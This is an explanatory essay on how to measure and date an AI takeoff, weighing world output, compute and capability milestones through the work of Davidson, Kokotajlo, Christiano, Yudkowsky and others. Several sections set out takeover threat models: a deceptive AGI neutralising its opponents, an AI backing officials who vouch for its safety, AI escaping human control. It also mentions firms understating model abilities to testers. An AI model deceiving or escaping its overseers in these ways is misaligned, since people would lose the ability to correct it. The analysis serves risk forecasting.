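# Choosing a metric for AI takeoff: world output, computing power or capability milestones

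## What an AI takeoff is and what can be measured

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability, or AI's effect on the world, grows much faster than before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and adds that the criteria for whether one has occurred are generally ambiguous. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists the meanings in use. The people he cites measure takeoff by clock time, the growth of the world economy, the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out, or how far a single AI project pulls ahead of everyone else. Barnett also uses "no takeoff" for the belief that AI will never push the economy into very fast growth, which he puts at perhaps 30% or more in one year.

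A timeline gives the date when some kind of AI arrives, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can, while a takeoff forecast describes how quickly change happens around and after that date. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines in 2020, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk comes from people who expect AGI soon but think AI will take very long to change the physical world. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, then estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes,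 then produces centuries of invention within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own supply chain, so the same change takes years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or keep its present pace.

Whether a faster takeoff comes with an earlier or a later AGI depends on what one holds fixed. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) argues that, for a given amount of computing needed to train AGI, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because weaker systems will have done less to speed up the work. But nobody knows how much computing AGI needs. If AGI is easy to build, Davidson writes in the summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it will tend to come sooner and the takeoff will tend to be faster. He cares about takeoff speed because a faster takeoff leaves less time for clear warnings, for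 safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and for AI progress to spread beyond one company or country.

### The chain from spending to output

Forecasters measure different points along one causal chain. Spending buys chips, which together with better algorithms increase the computing that AI developers can use to train and run their systems. More computing makes those systems more capable. People use them to produce more goods and services, and part of the extra income pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built this loop into an economic model called *GATE* (2025), whose three modules follow the same order, from AI development to automation of work to the wider economy.

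Physical compute is the amount of computing the installed chips can do. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimals, per second or per year. *GATE* takes as its reference the Nvidia H100, a leading chip for AI training when Epoch AI built the model. The H100 cost around $30,000 and could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which comes to roughly 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per year for each dollar. That price holds only for small orders. A large cluster also needs cooling, power and fast connections between chips, and at world scale the cost per unit of compute rises with investment because the semiconductor supply chain cannot expand quickly.

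Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, every FLOP now counts double. The studies behind *GATE* found that the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score has roughly halved every 9 to 16 months. For the largest training run at any moment, Davidson writes the relation as a product:

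effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities are multiplied together, their continuously compounded growth rates add up. In Davidson's worked example, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110% a year and takes about 13 years to increase a millionfold.

A better chip design improves only new chips, whereas a better algorithm also makes every installed chip more useful. Effective compute can therefore jump in a month when no data centre has changed, and a forecaster who only counts chips will miss it. Combining everything into one number also leaves out some factors. Epoch AI concedes that *GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of data, and that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension when the real gains may vary with the scale of the computation.

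Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. It has no natural unit, so Davidson uses the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He distinguishes this from the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, which also requires enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing them. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would replace almost nobody if the available hardware could run only one copy. These definitions are sensible, but Davidson admits that the quantities are mostly not straightforward to measure.

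Output is the part of the chain that official statistics measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Steel used in a car is counted only as part of the car's value, to avoid counting it twice. Real GDP adjusts for changes in the general level of prices, so it rises only when production does. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world, and here it always means the inflation-adjusted figure. To convert capability into output, Davidson takes world GDP to be about $100 trillion, with about half going to human labour, and estimates that automating 20% of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. The estimate assumes that organisations deploy AI wherever it is profitable, and many forecasts differ on this point.

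Besides the long loop through the economy there is a shorter one. Capable AI can work on AI itself, writing code, designing experiments and finding better algorithms, and that raises effective compute without anyone having sold anything. The four common ways of dating a takeoff each take their reading at a different place:

| What forecasters track | Where it sits in the chain | What a reading looks like |
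|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Physical and effective compute | FLOP per second, or the time that figure takes to double |
| Capability milestones | Capability | The date when AI can first do some defined thing |
| Pace of AI research | The short loop from capability back to algorithms | How many times faster research goes than it would without AI |
| Gross world product | Output | Growth per year, or the time output takes to double |

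### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of takeoff speed. Capability takeoff is how fast AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world grows, which he describes as the time from a significant effect to a transformative one. He suggests about $5 trillion a year of extra world output as the threshold for a significant effect. A transformative effect is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as economic growth about ten times faster than today's.

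A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. If AI systems quickly surpass human ability but regulation, safety concerns and equipment shortages keep them out of most workplaces, and these obstacles ease only over several decades, the impact takeoff is slow. The impact takeoff can also be the faster of the two if more advanced systems are easier to adopt and so spread more quickly, which lets output catch up with capability. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until an AI with goals hostile to ours seizes control by force, so economic statistics would look ordinary until then.

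*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, treats deployment as a separate stage between capability and impact. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then it becomes part of widely used products; then it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. The review cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, the median was 2116. The wording of the questions surely explains some of the 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

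Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capabilities, and GDP is a well-grounded measure of impact. But impact is harder to predict, because forecasters must first predict capabilities and then guess how long regulation, physical equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work will delay their effects. He trusts his capability forecasts more, though he grants that capabilities are difficult to track and that measures of them may rest on concepts that exist only inside a growth model. Capabilities would give earlier notice of a takeoff than GDP, which statisticians already publish, but there is no agreed way to measure them.

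### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Most of these metrics are essentially growth rates, which are useful to convert into doubling times. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years, *T*, satisfies (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> = 2, so *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
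|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 9% | about 8 years | 2.4 |
| 19% | about 4 years | 5.7 |
| 41% | about 2 years | 31 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row is roughly the world economy's recent growth rate, which Davidson put at 3% in 2023. The bottom row is an economy whose output doubles every year.

A growth rate can be high without rising. The computing used to train frontier AI models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, which means it doubles every five or six months. That is far faster than any economy has ever grown. But growth at a constant percentage, however large, is exponential, so it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no point that marks a takeoff.

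World output over the past millennium grew slowly by comparison, but for much of that time its growth accelerated. Davidson calculated its doubling times from historical data compiled by David Roodman. The doubling time was 539 years for the period ending in 1500, 223 years for the period ending in 1820, 83 by 1870 and 33 by 1913. The acceleration then faded. The doubling time was 31 years by 1940, 26 by 1962 and 15 by 1977, then rose to 23 by 2000 and fell to 19 by 2019.

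Some tests of takeoff measure the growth rate, and others measure how abruptly it rises. Barnett's threshold of 30% growth in a year is a test of the rate, so an economy that had grown steadily at 31% for a century would pass it every year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tests for abruptness by asking whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Davidson generalises this criterion by taking the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2, and a larger ratio means a more sudden change. He also uses a simpler measure, the number of years between 5% growth and 20% growth. He says this is easier to picture than the ratios but more arbitrary, because it depends on the two endpoints chosen.

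One measure of AI progress can grow steadily while another accelerates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models installed compute as growing at a constant rate and measures capability on an index from 0 to 1. More capable systems make research more productive, so the same compute yields research ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. When developers go at full speed, capability takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the index and about 3 on the second. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than data, but they show how someone tracking chips and someone tracking capability could disagree about whether anything had sped up.

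The same thing can happen between AI and the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on an online forum, splits output into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and notes that AI may have no major effect on the total until just before it becomes overwhelming. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-driven output starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3% a year. Total growth stays below 5% for five years, then reaches 5.6% in the sixth year, 19% in the ninth and 30% in the tenth.

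Analysts with accurate figures can disagree about when the takeoff happened in that world. One who follows only the AI sector sees it double every year from the outset, with no acceleration. One who waits for world growth to pass 5% picks the sixth year, and one who waits for 30% picks the tenth. Real forecasts can differ by more than this. Sarma and colleagues remark that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Anyone who has to act on a takeoff date needs to work out why a single future can have several, how many years can separate them, and which one is relevant to their decision.

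## Choosing a metric by the question it has to answer

People use takeoff dates to make different decisions. A safety researcher needs to know how much time is left to make AI safer. A government may want warning before very powerful systems arrive, or a number that brings a law into force when it passes a set threshold. Others want to know when AI will change living standards. A metric can work well for one purpose and badly for another, so it makes sense to choose the purpose first.

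Forecasters have often used gross world product (GWP) for all of these questions. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* lists several examples. Some forecasters define transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Others apply Christiano's four-year-doubling criterion, or extend the historical growth curve to guess when such AI will come. In David Roodman's model, the median date for GWP reaching infinity is 2047, and Kokotajlo calculates from this that transformative AI would arrive in 2037. People had also told him that anyone who gives even odds to transformative AI by 2032 must give nearly even odds to 8% world growth by 2025. He thinks each of these uses is either mistaken or needs a caveat.

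### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's objection starts from the goal of reducing risk. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He kept having to explain the idea in conversations about careers. If someone's training will become useful in ten years and the point of no return is five years away, the training comes too late, even if no AI takes power for fifteen years.

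He gives three examples of worlds that have passed this point although no AI rules anything. In one, a company has a superhuman AI that it keeps contained but cannot align with the goals people intend. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that nobody can win the political argument for slowing down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments no longer take AI risk seriously. World output could be growing at its usual rate in the first and third worlds, and most tests of general AI ability would also fail to detect the third.

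The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that, for existential risk, we should focus on when we can still act rather than when the disaster happens. But nobody can identify the point of no return from a chart. Kokotajlo grants that influence may decline over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that gradual loss is the normal case, so any single date is only an approximation. The point of no return is therefore better treated as something a metric should help predict than as a metric itself.

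### Two effects of one cause

The main argument against GWP has three steps. First, faster world growth would be an effect of AI capabilities. Kokotajlo thinks it very unlikely that something else, such as fusion power, space mining or 3D printing, could speed up the world economy within twenty years. He compares predicting AI from economic growth to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. Second, an AI-caused point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities. Third, the two effects may come from different capabilities and may take different amounts of time to appear.

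This can be written as two sums:

date when growth accelerates = date of growth-raising capabilities + time for them to spread

date of the point of no return = date of dangerous capabilities + time for them to do their damage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI able to escape human control arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. If that AI spreads in two years instead of six, growth accelerates in 2032, a year before the point of no return. Using either date to estimate the other would require showing that the two kinds of capability arrive close together and that the two delays are about equally long.

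Kokotajlo then describes ways the point of no return could come first. For example, winning at politics or war might be easier for an AI than speeding up a whole economy. New capabilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating enough jobs to raise world growth requires AI that costs less than people, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes.

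In other scenarios, AI becomes dangerous before output has had time to rise much. Raising output means designing products, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms. An AI that wanted power might only need to neutralise its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers. It could do so by supporting the officials and executives who already say that its safety measures work. People who dismiss the risk could use ordinary AI tools to win the argument, with much the same effect, and widespread persuasion tools could make it harder for anyone to think clearly about AI. Research tools might also improve so quickly that, by the time the early ones lift world growth above 3%, a later one is already dangerous.

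Output could also stay low because superpowers in a kind of cold war keep their best AI to themselves. Causing a global catastrophe might also be easier than causing an economic boom. Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors who could already cause a catastrophe and none who could cause a boom. Or all the important skills might arrive together, and growth would then accelerate shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. Finally, he allows that he may have missed something.

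A list like this shows that the point of no return could come first, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo is right that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but one could also list many ways for output to accelerate first. He says that the arguments are not conclusive and that growth might accelerate years before the point of no return. His more modest conclusion, that GWP is only loosely connected to the date that matters for reducing risk, is much better supported because it requires only that the gap between the two dates is uncertain.

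One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks to accelerate growth, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might well be able to do the tasks that one kind of takeover requires. He explained in the comments that by acceleration he means growth of roughly 9% a year or more. His reply is weaker against someone who watches for a rise from 3% to 5%, which would need much less automation but would also be harder to distinguish from an ordinary boom.

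Another objection is that GWP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would give up that precision for a definition that captures the right thing. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better proxy than GWP. Share prices can rise before output does because investors pay for expected future profits, but an AI might become dangerous without becoming profitable.

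### The European conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo also argues from history that people outside Europe had passed something like a point of no return before a chart of world output would have shown anything unusual. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world output began growing much faster only around 1850. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as being like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

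The dates are open to question, however. A commenter on the essay used historical population estimates, which are a rough guide to output in an era when most extra production went into feeding more people:

| Period | UK population growth per year | World population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

On these figures, growth was already accelerating well before 1700, especially in Britain, and Roodman's data on world output also show an acceleration before 1850. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, since growth should speed up there first. But he maintained that an observer would only have noticed a new trend around 1700, when the outcome was already settled. The commenter then gave a modern example in which US output doubles in 15 years,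 about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in 7. The observer becomes convinced only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported a gap between output and loss of control less strongly than he had thought.

The precedent also fits the Americas much better than Asia or Africa. In 1700 the Mughal and Qing empires still governed most of India and China. Britain gained control of Bengal only after 1757, and European powers divided up most of inland Africa in the 1880s, after world growth had accelerated.

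The conquests are also used to show that a small group with a modest advantage can win quickly, which matters for the claim that a takeover might take less time than an economic boom. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. But Kokotajlo recounts that in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés's roughly 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and smallpox had already spread through the region.

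A commenter argued that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean, and the commenter replied that Afonso had mostly taken trading posts rather than conquering whole civilisations. Kokotajlo then added a condition to his thesis, that the victims must already be in some disarray, which he thinks is common. With that condition, the cases suggest that takeovers can be fast, but they are little evidence of how far an AI takeover would precede an economic acceleration.

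### Defining a slow takeoff by what people could do about it

If the point of no return is what matters, a definition of takeoff speed should describe the period before it. Kokotajlo proposes calling a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold in the period leading up to the first major potential point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures happen before any catastrophic one, so people can learn from them.
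- The important AI systems differ from each other, instead of all being versions of the same model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about AI risk.
- Many projects share in AI progress, instead of a few being far ahead.
- The world is already strange, with important things happening fast and new technology changing the strategic situation.

He expects these conditions to go together only loosely with a slow takeoff in output, and describes two worlds where the definitions give different answers. In one, new technology takes years to reach the whole economy, but a deceptive AGI needs only a short time to neutralise its opponents. By the time the AGI exists, profitable weaker systems and a series of smaller accidents have alarmed everyone, and many competing projects are under way. All five conditions hold, so the takeoff is slow by his definition. But growth then jumps from 3% a year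 to 300% without a period at 30%, which is fast by Christiano's criterion.

In the other world, a government teams up with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres the people who might have restrained it. There is little warning, so the takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's definition. But the system is too expensive, and too restricted by safeguards, to transform the economy quickly. GWP doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion.

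In a later discussion, Kokotajlo put 70% on a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% on one defined by how quickly GWP doubled. Christiano put 30% on a fast takeoff. Quoting these forecasts without their definitions can exaggerate or hide a real disagreement.

The five conditions are harder to apply than a growth rate because they have no thresholds. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether one of them holds, so no one could use them to settle a bet. Kokotajlo accepts this, and also came to think the list was incomplete after commenters suggested adding how much people foresee the dangers and how well the parties cooperate. The list is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for naming a date.

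### Why Christiano expects output to move first

Christiano uses output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He expects the weaker systems, which might raise growth to 50% a year, to arrive years before systems that could raise it to 100%. He reasons that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a worse AGI would still have a large effect. He treats nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

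He cares about this because it affects what the world will look like when the most dangerous systems arrive. If he is right, AI will already have changed the world by then, and companies and governments will be paying close attention. Otherwise, the world may look much like today's. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on helping governments and companies to steer new technology, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

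Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about delays. Kokotajlo recalls Christiano telling him that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use a new system to speed up the economy in the months or years before someone builds a substantially better one. If that is right, useful AI would spread faster, and the main reason to expect output to lag behind AI capabilities would go away. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his position much.

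We can observe how quickly firms adopt AI, so evidence should narrow this part of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of a gap of less than three years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance of a gap of less than ten years. Delays that long would seriously weaken Christiano's argument from short development cycles, unless AI can also speed up its own adoption.

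In a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano describes a future in which investors put trillions of dollars into AI and computer hardware, and Google and its peers grow to 10–20% of the US economy. Growth on that scale could show up in output even if most other firms had changed little. He also allows for a fast takeoff if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds.

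### Yudkowsky's view that output may never show it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with Christiano more sharply than Kokotajlo does. In his exchange with Christiano, he says he mainly expects growth to continue at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. On this view, there would be no period of 30% or even 10% growth to observe.

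One of his reasons is that law and bureaucracy limit growth more than technology does. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes to getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change very little. A company able to build world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. He thinks AI could earn enormous sums where regulators cannot easily stop it, as happened with Bitcoin, but he doubts this would spread across the economy.

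Yudkowsky's other reason is that AI may become far more capable across a threshold. A nuclear reactor behaves very differently when each neutron produces slightly more than one new neutron instead of slightly less, and he thinks AI that improves itself could work the same way. A system just below the threshold would then have a much smaller effect than one just above it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague, added that many things must go right for output to double over four years first. AI must become good enough to transform the economy without leading to superintelligence in under four years, companies must choose to use it that way, and regulators must let them. Yudkowsky endorsed this account. The conditions are probably related, since an industry that earns trillions can lobby for friendlier rules. Treating them as independent would therefore make the outcome look less likely than it is.

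Christiano replied that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, then products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere, and they generally don't. He thought it very likely that gross world product would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Yudkowsky then asked what evidence for his own view people could observe before the end of the world. Christiano suggested, among other things, a sudden jump in ability in some area that people care about, but the two did not settle on a test.

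GWP growth of 10% caused by AI would be strong evidence that a takeoff had begun, and would favour Christiano's view. Ordinary growth is what we would see if powerful AI were decades away, but Yudkowsky also expects to see it just before a catastrophe. Fast GWP growth can therefore serve as a warning, but ordinary growth is not reassuring.

### Policies that switch on at a threshold

A government may instead want a metric to decide in advance when a policy should take effect. The economist Phil Trammell argues that laws normally follow events, and that this works only when events are slow. If AI speeds up much of the world but not legislatures, governments will respond in time only if they have already agreed what to do in each case.

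Trammell gives the example of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some people want one now because they expect AI to push wages down, and others object that wages have not fallen. They might agree on a payment that starts to grow only if the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of property and machines instead of workers, passes 80%. The share is now around 50%, according to Davidson's figures. Trammell suggests the same compromise for safety rules, since people who doubt that AI will soon be very powerful might accept regulation that applies only if its capabilities pass a certain threshold. He thinks well-chosen economic indices could track some of the important effects of AI more directly than tests of AI models do.

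A policy tied to real GDP growth might never start, because real GDP can grow slowly while the production of many goods explodes, or it might start by mistake during the recovery from a recession. The capital share is a fairly good trigger for a basic income because it is close to the problem the payment is supposed to solve, although it could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices. It would be a poor trigger for safety rules because, if Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, the rules would come into force after the point of no return. Trammell says he now thinks growth and the risks from AI are much less closely linked than he used to.

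A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. If crossing it would bring new rules, an AI company could keep a strong model away from testers, or test it in ways that understate its abilities. The index therefore has to be hard for the regulated companies to control, and officials have to receive it quickly enough to act on it.

### Living standards

GWP looks most natural as a measure of whether AI is making people better off, since it counts the goods and services they produce. But O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject it even for this purpose in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that explosive growth could do great environmental damage. They would judge AI by the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" framework, which sets minimum levels for things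 like health, education and employment, and maximum levels for pressures like climate change and water use. In their hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens employment, equality and water use.

People dispute how much extra income improves wellbeing in rich countries, and many people in poor countries would clearly benefit from more output. But the scenario illustrates what a single total leaves out, because GWP could double while most people's incomes fell. O'Neill and colleagues are also answering a different question from the one Kokotajlo and Christiano are arguing about. O'Neill and colleagues' measures would show whether AI is doing good, and there is no particular reason to expect them to change before powerful AI arrives.

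The table sets out what each purpose requires.

| Purpose | What the metric needs | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the time left to reduce risk | It tracks the capabilities that could cause a loss of control, including narrow ones like persuasion | Treating normal economic growth as proof that there is plenty of time |
| Deciding what safety work to do | It shows how much warning, variety and public concern there will be before the most dangerous systems | Assuming that slow growth in output means a gradual takeoff |
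| Getting warning before powerful AI | It changes early, and people receive the figures soon enough to respond | Waiting for a measure that changes only after firms have adopted AI widely |
| Triggering a policy | It is close to the problem the policy addresses, has a clear threshold, and is hard for companies to manipulate | Using one index for both income support and safety rules |
| Following living standards | It measures what people actually receive and how evenly they share it | Reading a rise in total output as a gain for most people |

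## Dating a takeoff by growth in gross world product

Forecasters have written unusually exact tests of takeoff based on gross world product (GWP). Most need only a list of yearly growth rates. Different tests can still give different dates for the same list, and a small change in the list can change the classification from a slow takeoff to a fast one.

### The tests in use

The best-known test is Christiano's four-year-doubling criterion from 2018, under which a takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling of world output begins before any four-year doubling has finished. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In effect, a takeoff is slow if the world spends a few years growing at around 19% a year before it grows at 100%.

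The word "slow" is misleading, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is one in which AI changes the world more, and sooner. Suppose a one-year doubling of output starts in 2040 in both a slow-takeoff world and a fast-takeoff world. In the slow-takeoff world, output has already doubled between 2036 and 2040, so people are richer and AI matters more in the late 2030s than in the fast-takeoff world. In the fast-takeoff world, as Christiano describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%.

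In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict also come later, counting from today. He is right, but the criterion depends only on the order of the two doublings.

He also raises the harder problem of what counts as output. If an AI consumed the solar system within days and that counted as a one-year doubling, he would be confident that no four-year doubling would come first. If output means what people produce and sell, the economy might end before either doubling happened, and the criterion would give no answer.

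Other tests set a threshold for growth in a single year, usually 10%, 30% or 100%, and are easier to apply because they need only one figure. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the 30% threshold in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). As of October 2025, its forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI.

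Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition therefore dates the arrival of the software instead of the growth. She adds that if such software arrived in some year, the economy would more than double within the next four years.

The condition about use matters because governments could keep strong AI out of fields like housing and medicine, as a forum writer worries in *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*. Cotra's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the software could do for growth. But this means the date can't be read from statistics. An analyst has to use an economic model to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every firm that could profit from the software used it. The threshold is also ten times ordinary growth,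 so it is 30% if ordinary growth is 3% and 37% if ordinary growth is 3.7%.

### Applying the tests to a growth series

The table follows two invented worlds that grow at the same rates for five years and then diverge. Output starts at 1, and each figure is for the end of the year.

| Year | Growth in world A | Output in world A | Growth in world B | Output in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | 3% | 1.03 |
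| 2 | 4% | 1.07 | 4% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.14 | 6% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.25 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.45 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.81 | 120% | 3.19 |
| 7 | 40% | 2.54 | | |
| 8 | 65% | 4.18 | | |
| 9 | 105% | 8.58 | | |

Under Christiano's criterion, a takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. The first four-year doubling is complete when a year's output is at least twice the output four years earlier. In world A this happens in year 7, when output is 2.2 times what it was in year 3. Growth first reaches 100% in year 9. That one-year doubling began at the end of year 8, a year after the four-year doubling had finished, so the takeoff is slow.

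In world B, the one-year doubling begins at the end of year 5. By then, output is only 1.4 times its level four years earlier, so no four-year doubling has finished, and the takeoff counts as fast.

The 10% threshold gives year 4 in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. The 30% threshold gives year 7 in world A and year 6 in world B, so the world with the fast takeoff reaches it first. Dating the takeoff from the first one-year doubling gives year 9 for world A, five years later than the 10% threshold.

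### What history offers as a precedent

Christiano meant his threshold to require faster growth than any in the historical record. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes a search for exceptions, using estimates of GWP from Wikipedia, most of which came from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, the researchers worked out how long output had taken to double, then checked whether any earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

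They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. To check the second exception, they noted that output had previously taken about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken around 45,000 years at the same pace. This exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which they date to around 9000 BC.

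The 300 years after 1300 narrowly missed the list. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but an earlier doubling within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 ruled the period out. Kokotajlo, the study's corresponding author, and his colleagues thought it might be a different kind of case because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was presumably recovery.

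The Industrial Revolution stayed within Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, which allows each doubling time of world output to be up to about four times shorter than the one before. Davidson calculated doubling times for the centuries up to 1913, and each was between 2.4 and 2.7 times shorter than the last. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be more abrupt, relative to what came before it, than the change from farming to industry. He once compared his threshold to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

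The evidence for the two exceptions is weak. Economists infer world output in 4000 BC largely from guesses about population. The estimates are also so far apart in time that they cannot show whether output doubled over the whole interval between them or within a few centuries. In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note warning that the spreadsheet behind its search was temporarily wrong. At best, the search found one episode that looks abrupt enough, the spread of farming. One episode is too few to give a probability for the next one, but it does make it hard to claim that a fast takeoff has no precedent.

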